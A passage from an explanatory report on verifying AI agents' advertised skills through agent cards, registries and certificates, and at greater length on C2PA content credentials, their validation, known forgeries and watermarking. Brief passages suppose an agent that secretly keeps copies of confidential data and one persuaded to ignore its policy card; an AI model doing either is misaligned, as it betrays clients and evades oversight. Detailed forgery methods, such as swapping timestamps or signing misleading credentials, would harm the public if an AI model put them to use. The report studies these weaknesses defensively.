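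Lotfi and colleagues call this a vulnerability, which seems a little strong. They reported only their two most severe findings to the protocol's maintainers, and neither was about cards. The web also doesn't verify a shop's advertisements, and few people consider that a flaw. But a shopper can look around before paying, whereas an orchestrating agent may choose a provider and hand over confidential data within seconds.

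One of those two severe findings does limit what the client can learn from a card. An agent may pass the work to another agent, which may pass it on again, and the protocol doesn't carry the original client's identity along the chain. Fenwick's card describes only Fenwick's agent, so the firm may never learn that a subcontractor translated the novel, let alone see the subcontractor's card.

### Testing a claimed skill

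The most direct check is a trial. The firm could send Fenwick's agent 20 passages that a human translator has already done, and compare the results. Twenty good translations would be useful but limited evidence, because an agent that fails 14% of the time would still pass all 20 in about one trial in 20. A longer trial would give a more precise estimate of the failure rate, but, as with tests of rented models, the agent could recognise the test or Fenwick could change the model afterwards. Attestation from secure hardware could reveal such a change if Fenwick supported it.

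A trial also tests ability, but the hospital in the earlier example needs to know whether the agent is honest as well. An agent can translate perfectly and still keep a copy of everything. The client sees only the finished translations, so it can't detect the copying however many trials it runs.

Registries could do some of the checking once for everybody. According to the A2A Project's *Agent Discovery*, A2A doesn't define a standard way to query a registry, so each registry sets its own terms. APIs.io grades cards against the specification, and in September it published *One Missing Field Keeps 53 Agent Cards Out of the Registry* (2026). This kind of check catches broken cards, but passing it is little evidence that the 2,667 skills APIs.io lists are described accurately, since a false claim can be correctly formatted.

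A draft system called Agentic Resource Discovery would have each domain publish a catalogue of its agents and tools for registries to collect. According to specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, it is meant to help an agent find the right service and judge whether connecting is safe. The *ARD Specification* has a section on tying each entry to its publisher, which should make impostors easier to spot. But a registry would have to run its own trials to find out whether Fenwick can translate novels. The registry could at least remove Fenwick from its listings after complaints, whereas it couldn't remove a card on Fenwick's own site.

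Complaints and ratings could form a reputation, which would reflect far more work than any trial. Reputation suits tasks whose results the client can judge, but a firm with no French speakers may give five stars to a fluent translation that leaves out a chapter. Eon's engineers had a related problem with their internal agents, because A2A didn't carry enough information about an answer's source for a second person to check it. Ratings are also easy to fake if new identities are easy to create, and an attacker who takes over a well-rated company's card gets its rating too.

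For sensitive work, Lotfi and colleagues propose third-party certificates. A testing body would examine a skill and sign a statement naming the skill, the agent, the agent's key and an expiry date. Before handing over the task, the client would check the certificate with the testing body's key, which it would get from its own trusted list and never from an address in the card. When the researchers added this rule to a formal model of the protocol, it blocked the false skill claims that had succeeded despite signatures.

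The model can't show whether a testing body does its job well. TRUSTe's certificates are a discouraging precedent, since certified sites had as many faulty P3P policies as the rest. A certificate would also cover the agent only as it was on the day of the test, and Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee later behaviour. It would still be better than the card alone, because the testing body would have its own reputation to lose. For now, a firm with a valuable manuscript would do better to let its agent compare cards only from a short list of companies it has a contract with.

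### Policy cards

A firm could write such a limit into a policy card, a format Mavračić (2025) proposed in *Policy Cards* for the rules an organisation's own agent must follow. The card is also a JSON file, but each rule names an action and a condition, and allows the action, denies it or sends it to a person for approval. In Mavračić's banking example, an agent may pay up to £2,000 to a familiar payee if the risk score is low. It needs approval to pay £1,000 or more to a new payee, and may not pay at all if the customer's identity check has failed. A validator confirms that the card is complete and its dates make sense, but it can't determine whether the rules cover every case. None of the three rules printed in the paper covers a low-risk payment of £2,500 to a familiar payee, so the bank would also need a default. The validator also can't make the agent obey the card. If the agent merely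 reads it, the agent's language model may misread a rule or be persuaded to ignore it. A safer arrangement, which Mavračić also describes, puts separate software between the agent and the payment system to check each action against the card and keep a log for auditors.

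## Content credentials: how a signed record is made, checked and forged

A content credential is a signed record of where a photograph, video or other media file came from and how people have edited it. The signature is required, whereas an operator can publish an agent card without one. The camera, editing program or AI image generator that produces the file writes the record and usually stores it inside the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, developed the format. Newspapers can use credentials to show where their photographs came from, and AI companies can use them to mark images as synthetic. Anyone can read them with a validator, which is often a website that accepts uploads.

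### What a credential contains

Suppose a photographer for the Gazette, the invented newspaper, takes a picture of a flood with an invented camera, the Halden X1. A simplified version of the credential would be:

```
ASSERTIONS
  actions      created; digitalSourceType = digitalCapture
  metadata     Halden X1; 3 March 2026, 14:05
  thumbnail    (small copy of the picture)
  data hash    7be0...41fa, leaving out bytes 2,000 to 42,000

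CLAIM
  made by      Halden X1, version 2.0
  list         name and hash of each assertion above

SIGNATURE
  certificate  Halden X1, valid until 1 March 2027
  signature    MEQCIF...
  timestamp    3 March 2026, 14:07
```

C2PA calls this record a manifest. In version 2.3 of the specification, C2PA (2026) describes how a camera builds one. The camera starts with the assertions, which are separate statements about the file. The actions assertion lists what has happened to the picture, and its digitalSourceType field gives the picture's origin. The value "digitalCapture" means a camera recorded it. An AI image generator would write "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" instead, and a platform's software can look for that value when it decides whether to label a picture as AI-generated.

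One assertion must contain a hash of the file, so that nobody can move the credential to a different picture. But the credential is stored inside the file, so adding it changes the file. The camera therefore leaves the credential's own bytes out of the hash and records which bytes it skipped. C2PA calls the skipped bytes an exclusion range.

The camera then writes the claim, which lists every assertion with its hash. The claim separates "created" assertions, which the signer vouches for, from "gathered" ones, which come from elsewhere. A caption typed by the photographer would be a gathered assertion. The signature protects it from later changes, but Halden doesn't vouch for its content.

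Next, the camera signs the claim with its private key and attaches its certificate. The certificate identifies the camera, not the photographer, because C2PA's list of accepted authorities has covered certificates for hardware and software since version 2.0 of the standard, in January 2024. That version also removed the standard's own field for preferences about AI training and data mining.

If the camera is online, it also sends a hash of the signature to a timestamping authority, a service that returns a signed statement of the current time. This proves that the signature existed by then.

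When the Gazette's picture editor crops the photograph, the editing program adds a second manifest with its own actions, file hash and signature. It normally keeps the camera's manifest too, so a reader can follow the picture's history.

### How a validator checks it

A validator carries out seven checks:

1. It finds the credential and confirms that the required parts are there and readable.
2. It follows the certificate back to the authority that issued it and looks for that authority on its trust list.
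3. It checks the signature against the claim.
4. It checks the timestamp against a separate list of timestamping authorities. If the timestamp is good, the validator asks whether the certificate was valid on that date. Otherwise it asks whether the certificate is valid today.
5. It may find out whether the authority has revoked the certificate.
6. It hashes each assertion and compares the result with the claim.
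7. It hashes the file, without the excluded bytes, and compares the result with the data hash.

Suppose a forger paints a second boat into the flood picture. The file's hash changes, so the last check fails. If the forger writes the new hash into the data hash assertion, that assertion no longer matches the claim. If the forger also updates the claim to match, the signature fails. The forger could sign the new claim with another key, but the certificate for that key wouldn't lead to an authority on the trust list. To pass every check, the forger needs a genuine camera or program to sign the altered picture as if it were an original.

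The specification calls a credential "valid" if the signature and dates pass its checks, and "trusted" if the certificate also traces back to an authority on the trust list. Every validator must accept the authorities on C2PA's list, but it can also accept others, and it may let users add individual signers they know. Two validators can therefore both follow the rules and give different results on whether a signer is trusted.

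### What the specification promises

C2PA says in its guiding principles that its specifications should be used only to establish whether assertions belong to the file, are correctly formed and are free from tampering. They should not be used to rate provenance data as "good" or "bad". C2PA adds in its security guidance that the design does not protect against someone removing a credential completely.

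A sound credential on the flood picture doesn't show that the flood happened in the town named in the caption, or that it happened this year. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write that validated provenance is not proof that content is true, and that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. Their report, *Media Integrity and Authentication*, is from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA.

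In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (April 2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues tested whether C2PA provides even its narrower guarantees. The team came from the company Hacker Factor, the US National Security Agency and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and version 0.1 of C2PA's certification programme. They also used formal methods, in which researchers describe a protocol mathematically and search for every way an attacker could interfere with it.

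They found two security goals that C2PA claims to meet, and added three that they think any such system needs:

| Goal | Meaning | Claimed by C2PA? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Validators detect changes to the credential | Yes |
| Weak file integrity | Validators detect changes to the file outside the exclusion range | Yes |
| Timestamp agreement | Signer and validator agree on the timestamp | No |
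| Validator consistency | Validators with the same rules and trust lists agree | No |
| Strong file integrity | Validators detect any change to the file | No |

Golaszewski and colleagues concluded that C2PA meets none of the five goals. Failing it on the three it never adopted is a little harsh, although users would probably expect all five. Its failure on the two it claims is more serious. That failure depends mainly on revoked certificates, because someone with a stolen key can change anything in a file and sign it again, and a validator that doesn't check for revocation will accept the result.

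### Replaceable timestamps

The timestamping authority stamps a finished signature, so the signature can't cover the timestamp. Anyone with the file can therefore delete the timestamp and request a new one without invalidating the signature.

Suppose there is another flood in September, and someone wants to pass off the Gazette's March picture as new. They replace the March timestamp with one dated 14 September. The new timestamp is genuine, since the signature did exist on 14 September, but someone who sees that date in a validator may well think the photograph was taken that day. Golaszewski and colleagues made such a change to a real image. The Verify site of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an organisation that promotes the standard, displayed the altered date without warning that it might not be the original.

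An honest authority stamps only the current time, so this trick can make a picture look newer but not older. The new date also has to fall before the camera's certificate expires. Once the certificate has expired, an attacker can instead delete the timestamp without replacing it. The validator then checks the expired certificate against today's date and rejects a genuine picture.

The camera's own record of the time, 3 March in this example, is in a signed assertion and would survive. But a timestamp six months later isn't suspicious in itself, because the camera may have been offline when it took the picture.

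### Optional revocation checks

A validator can check whether an authority has revoked a certificate by querying the status of that one certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), or by downloading a list of every certificate the authority has revoked. Downloading the list reveals much less to the authority than an OCSP query, which shows which certificate someone is checking and so perhaps whose photographs they are looking at.

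Golaszewski and colleagues write that C2PA made the checks optional to protect privacy but then allowed only OCSP and forbade the lists, which are better for privacy. According to the specification, C2PA rejected lists because they can be large and slow to download.

Under version 2.3, validators are supposed to try to check a certificate's status, but there is also a result code for a validator that "chose not to perform an online OCSP check". The code doesn't count as a failure, so the credential can still be valid.

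### The Nikon Z6 III

The best-documented forgery involved the Nikon Z6 III camera. On 27 August 2025 Nikon (2025) released an update that added content credentials, mainly for news organisations and other users who need a high level of trust. Nikon said the feature would let people "prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera". Photographers applied for a certificate through Nikon's cloud service and loaded it onto the camera. Nikon's manual describes the resulting record of the camera, the time and the photographer as difficult to tamper with.

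Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to make the camera sign a picture it hadn't taken. The camera can combine several exposures into one picture, and one of them can be an existing raw file (unprocessed image data from a camera). Horshack used a raw file from a second Z6 III, which had no certificate, in a multiple exposure on the first camera, which signed the result. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported the flaw on 4 September, along with Nikon's reply that it was investigating. Nikon also noted that the feature was technically in beta, although anyone with the camera could use it.

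Authenticity, integrity and binding all held at this point. A genuine Nikon camera had signed the record, nobody had altered it afterwards, and the hash matched the file. But the record was false, because the picture had come from another camera.

Nikon later said it had confirmed the problem on 4 September. It then suspended the service, and Nikon Rumors published the notice on 5 September in *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). The suspension stopped photographers from installing new certificates, but those who already had one could keep signing as long as they didn't connect the camera to Nikon's cloud, which would have deleted the certificate. This was a failure of freshness, since the certificates still marked cameras as trusted when Nikon no longer trusted them.

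Horshack then used Google's Gemini to create a picture of a pug flying an airliner and wrote a program to convert it into Nikon's raw format. He grafted the converted data onto a raw file from the second camera, and the first camera signed the result. An online validator accepted it. The picture had only two tones because Horshack hadn't finished the colour conversion, so it wouldn't have fooled many people, but he expected no difficulty in principle with full colour.

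Shortly before 22 September, Nikon emailed registered photographers to say it would invalidate every certificate it had issued between the launch and the suspension. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users* reproduces the email in full. Credentials already attached to pictures, including genuine photographs, could no longer serve as proof of provenance. Nikon couldn't exempt earlier credentials by choosing a cut-off date, because the flaw had been there from the first day.

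Revocation had little effect on what the public saw. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that the available validators didn't check for revocation by default. When a user forced the check, Horshack's pictures correctly failed. Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source validator, to make the check automatic. heise online's *Photo news* also reported that other checking sites still accepted the falsified pictures. This was another failure of freshness, caused this time by validators that didn't check the up-to-date information available.

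Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues tried Horshack's AI picture on two validators certified by C2PA. Adobe's Inspect marked the signature as valid and a site called Verifieddit marked it as invalid, but neither showed the revocation.

The researchers' dates for this test are inconsistent. Their policy summary, dated 23 April 2026, puts Nikon's revocation in November 2025 and the test "over six months later", but less than six months passed between the start of November and the summary's date. Nikon sent its email in September, and Horshack's pictures were already failing the forced check by 22 September. Counting from September gives about seven months, so the researchers probably got the month of the revocation wrong and the interval right.

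### Validators that disagree

The two results for Horshack's picture were part of a wider pattern. Golaszewski and colleagues found that widely used validators sometimes contradicted each other about whether a file was valid, and even about whether AI had generated it. They blame missing information, overly permissive rules and certification that doesn't include a source code review.

The specification leaves a lot of room for such differences. A validator doesn't have to support more than one version of the standard, and it is allowed to ignore any part of a record that uses an unsupported version and process the rest. Suppose an AI company marks an image using a newer type of actions assertion. An older validator could skip the assertion and show no sign of AI, while a newer one displays a label.

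In version 2.3, C2PA added a field where the signer can state which version of the specification it used. That should help developers find the cause of a disagreement. But the field is optional, and the specification allows validators to ignore it.

### The Pixel 10 Pro's location data

A file can also change without failing validation if the change falls inside an exclusion range. The credential itself must be in one, but signers can exclude other data too. Version 2.2, released in May 2025, explicitly allowed them to exclude ordinary photo metadata, such as the location recorded by a phone.

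Google's Pixel 10 Pro, a phone whose camera has C2PA certification, does this with GPS coordinates. Golaszewski and colleagues took a picture with one and changed the location. Proofmode Verify, a certified validator, didn't detect the change and displayed the false location. Someone could change the location on the Gazette's flood picture to another town in the same way, and the signature would still be valid.

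The exclusion makes sense because people often want to remove their location before they share a picture. If the hash covered the coordinates, it would no longer match once they were deleted.

C2PA could also correctly answer that the phone never vouched for the location, because under the specification signers vouch only for created assertions. A location elsewhere in the file isn't one, even when the hash covers it. But few people who see a map beside a valid signature will know the difference. The specification advises signers to protect such metadata where possible and to copy what they can vouch for into a signed assertion. It also defines codes that indicate when a signer has excluded extra data, so a validator could warn its users.

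### The Arizona pilot image

The specification gives an example of a camera photograph whose credential "would remain valid indefinitely". An image from a pilot run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. Golaszewski and colleagues report that both Verify and Adobe's Inspect rejected it.

They attribute failures of this kind partly to expired certificates. In the flood picture example, the camera's certificate expires on 1 March 2027. If someone checks the picture that June, the validator uses the timestamp to confirm that the certificate was valid on 3 March 2026, and accepts the signature. If the camera had no connection on the day of the picture and nobody added a timestamp later, the validator uses the date in June and rejects the signature. The same happens if the timestamp comes from an authority that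 the validator doesn't recognise. The specification recommends timestamps but doesn't require them.

A year is too short for many official uses. Golaszewski and colleagues point out that US rules require people to keep election records for 22 months, political advertising files for two years and some financial records for 25 months.

### Certification and C2PA's side

C2PA's conformance programme certifies cameras, editing programs, validators and other products. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, the programme relies largely on what manufacturers report about their own products, nobody examines how the products work or reads their source code, and validators have no security requirements to meet. A product's certificate is therefore close to another factual declaration by its maker, which would explain how two certified validators could disagree about the same file.

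Young and colleagues describe the programme more favourably. They write that since version 2.3 it has defined and enforced security levels for signing certificates, so a validator can distinguish a well-protected device from a weaker one. It also has a public registry where anyone can look up certified products. The two accounts are compatible because the security levels apply to products that sign files, while the main complaint concerns products that check them. Golaszewski's team also examined an early version of the programme. Still, Young and colleagues say that C2PA must ensure that certificates reflect the security a device really offers, and self-reporting is a weak way to do that.

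Before the study appeared, C2PA (2025) argued that it uses the same kind of certificates as secure websites and signed PDF files, and that this model has worked for decades. Golaszewski and colleagues agree that the underlying cryptography is well tested, but they object to how C2PA has combined the components. C2PA has fixed flaws before, and it stated in its notes on version 2.1 (September 2024) that it had addressed every publicly disclosed vulnerability.

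Golaszewski and colleagues say that Google adopted some of their suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro and that C2PA adopted some in version 2.3. They say version 2.4, released in April 2026, addresses none of their remaining concerns. They call C2PA a promising idea but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

### What a new version could repair

Most of the flaws in the study come from choices that C2PA could change. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend most of the repairs below, and each would have a cost:

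| Flaw | Possible repair | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replaceable timestamps | Put evidence of the time in a signed assertion | The camera needs a connection before it signs |
| Optional revocation checks | Require them, and allow downloadable lists | Lists can be large, and an offline validator may have an old one |
| Disagreeing validators | Require certified validators to give the same results | Some existing tools would lose their certification |
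| Unprotected metadata | Hash all of it, and add a signature when someone removes a part | Sharing a picture without its location becomes more complicated |
| Expiry | Require a trusted timestamp | Offline cameras would have to get one later |
| Self-reported certification | Require independent security audits | Manufacturers face delays and fees |

Horshack could still have produced his picture with all these repairs in place, because the fault was a bug in Nikon's camera, not in C2PA's format, and C2PA's rules can't prevent every camera bug. An audit might have found the bug before the launch, and compulsory revocation checks would have limited the damage afterwards.

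Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera can't provide high-confidence provenance. They recommend building secure enclaves, like those used for attested model tests, into the device. They also suggest that validators display credentials from less secure devices in a way that discourages overreliance. An enclave would make the signing key harder to steal, but it would help against Horshack's method only if the camera also controlled which image data reached the enclave.

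A dishonest signer is a more basic problem. Suppose a company with a genuine certificate sells AI-generated news pictures and writes "digitalCapture" in every one. The signature, certificate, timestamp and hashes would all pass, and every validator would accept the pictures until the certificate authority revoked the company's certificate. Before that could happen, someone would have to expose the company by other means, such as finding the people supposedly in the pictures.

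Even an honest signer can produce a misleading record. Horshack's first demonstration used a photograph of a screenshot, which he passed from one camera to the other. If he had pointed the certified camera at the screen instead, it would have signed the picture even if its software had no flaw, and "digitalCapture" would have been accurate. C2PA has an optional assertion for a depth map, which records how far each part of the scene was from the camera. A depth map could expose a flat screen, but only if the camera can make one and the validator or viewer examines it.

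## Content credentials that are removed or contradict a watermark

A credential on the Gazette's flood picture helps readers only if it is still attached when the picture reaches them. The credential is usually stored in the same file as the image data, so a copy of the image data alone lacks it. A screenshot also lacks it, because it records only what is on the screen. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that resizing, converting or uploading a file can remove the credential too. People often remove credentials by accident. The Decoder found that a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, kept its credential when the user clicked the download button but lost it when the user right-clicked and chose "Save as".

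A file without a credential may be an AI image that has lost its credential or a photograph from a camera that never made one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the credential "silent when absent". A platform could discourage removal by treating every file without a credential as suspect, but *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that people would then need to attach credentials to everything, including genuine photographs, and websites would have to preserve them.

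### Tests of social platforms

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora in October 2025, confirmed that it had a credential, and posted it to eight platforms. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real. Its notice, "Altered or synthetic content", was in the description, which viewers had to click to see.

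The same month, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported a larger test. It had published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms labelled 169 of the posts (33%). TikTok labelled content from its own AI tool but none of the other AI videos.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) ran the newest test, reported in *Drowning in AI Slop*. On 21 September they uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools to four platforms, though only the videos went to YouTube. After 24 hours the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

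| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 (Indicator) | Labelled in September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 files |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 files |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 files |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 videos |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the files came from different sets of tools and the September sample was small. Still, Instagram's improvement is too large for these factors alone to explain.

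IPTC, the news standards body, used the March results to infer which signals each platform was probably reading. Google and OpenAI put their AI disclosure in a content credential, while Meta put it in an ordinary metadata field. LinkedIn recognised all the Google and OpenAI files but none of Meta's. Pinterest recognised Meta's and OpenAI's but not Google's, which used a different version of the C2PA standard. Each platform therefore missed one of the three companies' files, which probably explains why both scored 67%.

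In September, 15 of the 17 files had a machine-readable signal, so most of the missing labels were failures to read or act on one. X labelled files from its own model, Grok, and from Gemini, OpenAI and Runway, but missed those from Adobe and CapCut, which had readable credentials. The three outside tools that X recognised all use Google's invisible watermark, SynthID. X may be looking for that watermark, though it doesn't disclose its methods.

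A label also doesn't mean the platform has kept the credential. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts wherever they could and found that the platforms had removed most of the original signals, but the ones that Google's and OpenAI's checkers look for generally survived.

Platforms labelled deepfakes in ordinary posts less often than they labelled the test files. The same team examined 400 posts found by searching for words such as "flood" and "war", and judged 43 to be deepfakes. Only 14 of the 43 had a platform label. Some people who posted the other 29 may have removed the signals first or used tools that don't add them.

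### What platforms and AI companies have changed

All four platforms in the September test now label some AI content automatically and let users label their own. X started doing this only recently. In January 2026, its only relevant measure was Community Notes, the corrections that users write, according to a British parliamentary briefing that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite. TikTok has started attaching its own content credential to files it labels, so the disclosure can remain in the file after someone downloads it. Some downloads from YouTube also contained C2PA data.

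In May YouTube introduced an internal detector that doesn't depend on credentials alone. It may explain how the site labelled a video from the AI company Luma even though the video had only a visible logo. A creator can remove a label this detector applied, but not one based on a more reliable signal.

AI companies have also made their signals easier to check. OpenAI added SynthID to its images in May, opened a public checker, and extended both to audio in July. That month, according to Lead Stories (2026), Google's Gemini app could recognise SynthID only in content from Google's own tools, so a fact-checker with a suspected ChatGPT image had to use OpenAI's site. By September, Rijsbosch and colleagues were using Gemini to detect SynthID in OpenAI and Runway files.

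In August, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies whose AI tools make images, video or audio. They found none for seven of the companies. Only one of the six detectors they did find identified every test image from its own company's tool.

### Recovering a lost credential

A watermark can help recover a credential that someone has removed. Before the Gazette publishes its flood picture, its software could hide the number 48213 in tiny changes to the pixels and store a copy of the credential under that number in a database. If a reader later finds a screenshot, they can use a detector to extract the number and look up the credential.

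A fingerprint does the same job as a watermark without changing the picture. Software shrinks or simplifies the image and computes a short code from the result, so small edits usually change the code little or not at all. It then searches a database for similar codes. Unlike SHA-256, this kind of hash can give two different pictures the same code, so a person should confirm each match. C2PA calls both watermarks and fingerprints "soft bindings" because they still work after changes that would break an exact hash.

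A detector can also find a watermark that isn't there. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) shows how this risk depends on the length of the hidden message. If an unmarked picture produces random bits, the chance that they match a particular 16-bit message is 1 in 65,536 (2¹⁶). A platform that checked a million unmarked pictures for that message would expect about 15 false matches. With a 256-bit message, a detector can accept a match when only 75% of the bits are correct, and the chance of a false match is still below one in a trillion.

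Real pictures may not behave like random bits, so researchers also test detectors on unmarked files. A small test is weak evidence of a low false-match rate, even if the detector makes no mistakes. For the usual 95% confidence interval to lie below one in 1,000, the detector would need to make no mistakes on 3,688 independent files.

### Watermarks and AI editing

Compression and cropping change a picture slightly, whereas an AI editor may redraw all of it. In *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, Lee and Cho (2026) tested eight research watermarks against five AI editing methods. They started with 100 image descriptions and made five kinds of edits, such as swapping an object or changing the style. None of the edits was intended to remove the watermark.

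After one edit, detectors still found seven of the eight watermarks at least 98.6% of the time. They found the eighth, Tree-Ring, 63% to 80% of the time, depending on the editor. Lee and Cho then made seven ordinary changes, such as compression and blurring, to separate copies of each edited picture. On average, detectors still found four of the watermarks at least 99% of the time, three of them 80% to 97% of the time, and Tree-Ring 36% to 47% of the time. In another test, the detection rate for Tree-Ring fell from 98% to 6% after five edits in a row, while the rate for five of the other watermarks stayed at 100%.

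These results are encouraging, but the detectors had a target false alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, a platform checking a million unmarked pictures would wrongly flag about 10,000. A stricter threshold would miss more real watermarks. The study also didn't test how well SynthID or Meta's Pixel Seal survives.

*Editing Away the Evidence* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is more pessimistic about routine edits. It gives a theoretical argument that AI editors erase faint signals, but it describes its result tables as "hypothetical but realistic", so the numbers in them aren't evidence.

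Deliberate removal is harder for a watermark to withstand. A report for Microsoft by Young and colleagues cites methods that remove watermarks almost perfectly with little damage to the picture. It also warns that a public detector can help an attacker, who can keep altering a file and resubmitting it until the detector finds nothing. OpenAI limits how often people can use its checker, partly for reasons like this.

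### A valid credential on a watermarked AI image

Sometimes an image's credential and watermark both survive but disagree. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) showed how to produce an AI image whose credential presents it as a person's edited picture while its watermark identifies it as AI-made. The method doesn't require breaking any cryptography.

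The team generated 500 images with the model Stable Diffusion XL and used Pixel Seal to hide a 256-bit message in each. They then signed two versions of every image. The relevant parts of the two credentials were:

```
HONEST                                    MISLEADING
action: created                           action: edited
digitalSourceType:                        (no digitalSourceType)
  trainedAlgorithmicMedia
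softwareAgent: StableDiffusionXL/1.0      softwareAgent: PhotoEditor/2.0
```

C2PA doesn't require a signer to state that AI made a picture, so the misleading credential is correctly formed. Someone could get a similar result without lying. They could screenshot an AI image, which removes the original credential, then brighten the screenshot in an editing program that signs its exports. The new credential would accurately record the edit but omit everything before it.

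The researchers checked one of their images with the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site in three forms. The site showed no credential for the unsigned version. It labelled the version with the honest credential as AI-generated and named the model. It labelled the version with the misleading credential as human-edited and didn't mention AI. Both signed versions triggered a warning about an unrecognised issuer, because the team had made its own certificate. A forger using a commercial editing program with a recognised certificate would avoid that warning.

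The watermark detector correctly read 99.9% of the hidden bits on average, whichever credential was attached. To imitate normal handling, the team also compressed or cropped images, or simulated screenshots of them, before signing. The worst single result was 90.2%, well above the 75% needed for detection.

Each checker was right about the part of the file it examined. Nemecek and colleagues propose running both and comparing the answers:

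| Credential | AI watermark | Result of the joint check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or invalid | Not found | No evidence from either signal |
| Missing or invalid | Found | Evidence of AI, but no history |
| Valid | Not found | Only the credential to go on |
| Valid and discloses AI | Found | The signals agree |
| Valid but doesn't disclose AI | Found | Contradiction |

The joint check classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 2,000 contradictory ones. This was a fairly easy task, because the team had added both signals itself and the check needs only a few if-then rules. More importantly, every test image was AI-generated and the third row of the table had no examples, so the experiment doesn't show how often the check would wrongly flag a genuine photograph. The team used only one watermark and didn't test any social platforms.

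OpenAI's checker comes close to this design. According to OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the checker looks for a credential and SynthID in an image but reports them separately, with no overall verdict. If someone gave a ChatGPT image a misleading credential from another company's editing program, the checker could report a trusted credential from that company, no OpenAI credential, and a SynthID watermark. The person or program reading the results would have to notice the conflict.

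### When Microsoft would give a confident verdict

Young and colleagues asked which combinations of signals justify a confident result. They assumed that a company had created and signed a file in a secure data centre, added a watermark, stored a fingerprint, and linked all three in its databases. They counted three possible outcomes for the credential, five for the watermark and five for the fingerprint. These outcomes can combine in 60 ways once attacks and errors are considered.

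Only 20 combinations gave high confidence. In these, either the file has a valid credential whose hash matches the file, or the credential is missing but a watermark leads to a stored credential whose hash matches.

The hash requirement makes the second situation rarer. The hash can still match if a program deletes the credential without changing the image data, but not if a platform compresses the picture or someone takes a screenshot. In those cases the watermark may still lead to the right record, but Young and colleagues would class the result as low confidence, because someone could also have changed the picture in other ways. A fingerprint match alone can never give high confidence. Young and colleagues recommend showing the public only high-confidence results and making the others available to forensic investigators.

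Microsoft's procedure could miss the contradiction that Nemecek and colleagues found, because it doesn't check the watermark once a credential passes. The researchers' own images would fail because their certificate wasn't on a trust list, but an image from a recognised editing program would pass with high confidence. Microsoft uses "high confidence" to mean that the file and its record are unchanged since signing, but a viewer could easily take it to mean that the picture is a photograph.

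Letting the watermark overrule the credential also carries a risk, because Young and colleagues don't count watermarks as resistant to forgery. If an attacker could add an AI watermark to the Gazette's genuine flood picture, the joint check would report a contradiction and people might dismiss the picture. So a contradiction is better treated as a reason for a person to investigate than as proof of a fake.

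### Real photographs labelled as AI

Photographers have already had real work labelled as AI-made. In 2024 Meta began adding AI labels to images on Facebook and Instagram. The Verge reported that Meta later changed the wording to "AI Info" because photographers complained about labels on pictures they had edited in Photoshop, which attaches content credentials automatically. Vít's *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI* describes the same frustration among people who had simply taken a photograph. In August 2026 YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* reported similar complaints about TikTok, YouTube and Substack.

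The underlying record may be accurate in such cases. Suppose the Gazette's picture editor uses an AI tool to remove a speck of dust from the flood picture. The credential correctly records the use of AI, but a platform reduces this to a label that makes the whole flood look invented. Young and colleagues point out that an attacker could deliberately make a trivial AI edit to a photograph they want people to disbelieve. They suggest that checkers show a thumbnail of the original and mark the edited area, so that viewers can judge whether the edit matters.

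An attacker may not need an AI tool if the platform trusts unsigned metadata. IPTC defines a Digital Source Type field that uses the same values as C2PA, including "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". Meta's AI tool writes that value in ordinary, unsigned photo metadata. Anyone with a free metadata editor could add it to the flood picture or delete it from an AI image. IPTC interpreted the March results as showing that Instagram relied on this field and ignored credentials. By September, Instagram was labelling files that had credentials, but most of those files also had other metadata, so the test doesn't show which signal it used.

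A valid credential in the same file may not reveal the change, as with the Pixel 10 Pro's location data. Young and colleagues want public checkers to ignore unsigned fields, but IPTC recommends that AI companies write the disclosure in both signed and unsigned fields so that more platforms find it. This will produce more correct labels as long as most people leave metadata alone, but it won't stop someone from adding a false one.

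### The privacy objection

WITNESS, which helps people use video to document human rights abuses, has warned that provenance systems could endanger the people filming. Suppose a bystander records soldiers beating a protester. A credential with the time, place and device would help an investigator confirm the video, but the police could use the same details to find the bystander. If the bystander leaves the credential out, viewers who have come to expect one may dismiss the recording.

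A credential doesn't have to identify anybody. C2PA certificates now name the camera or program, and a phone can omit the location. Young and colleagues want lawmakers to treat privacy as a critical part of provenance rules, and accept identity information when people deliberately include it. OpenAI tells users of its checker not to infer an account or a creator from the result. These limits are sensible, but if a camera signs every picture with the same certificate, someone who can link one picture to the camera's owner can link the rest.

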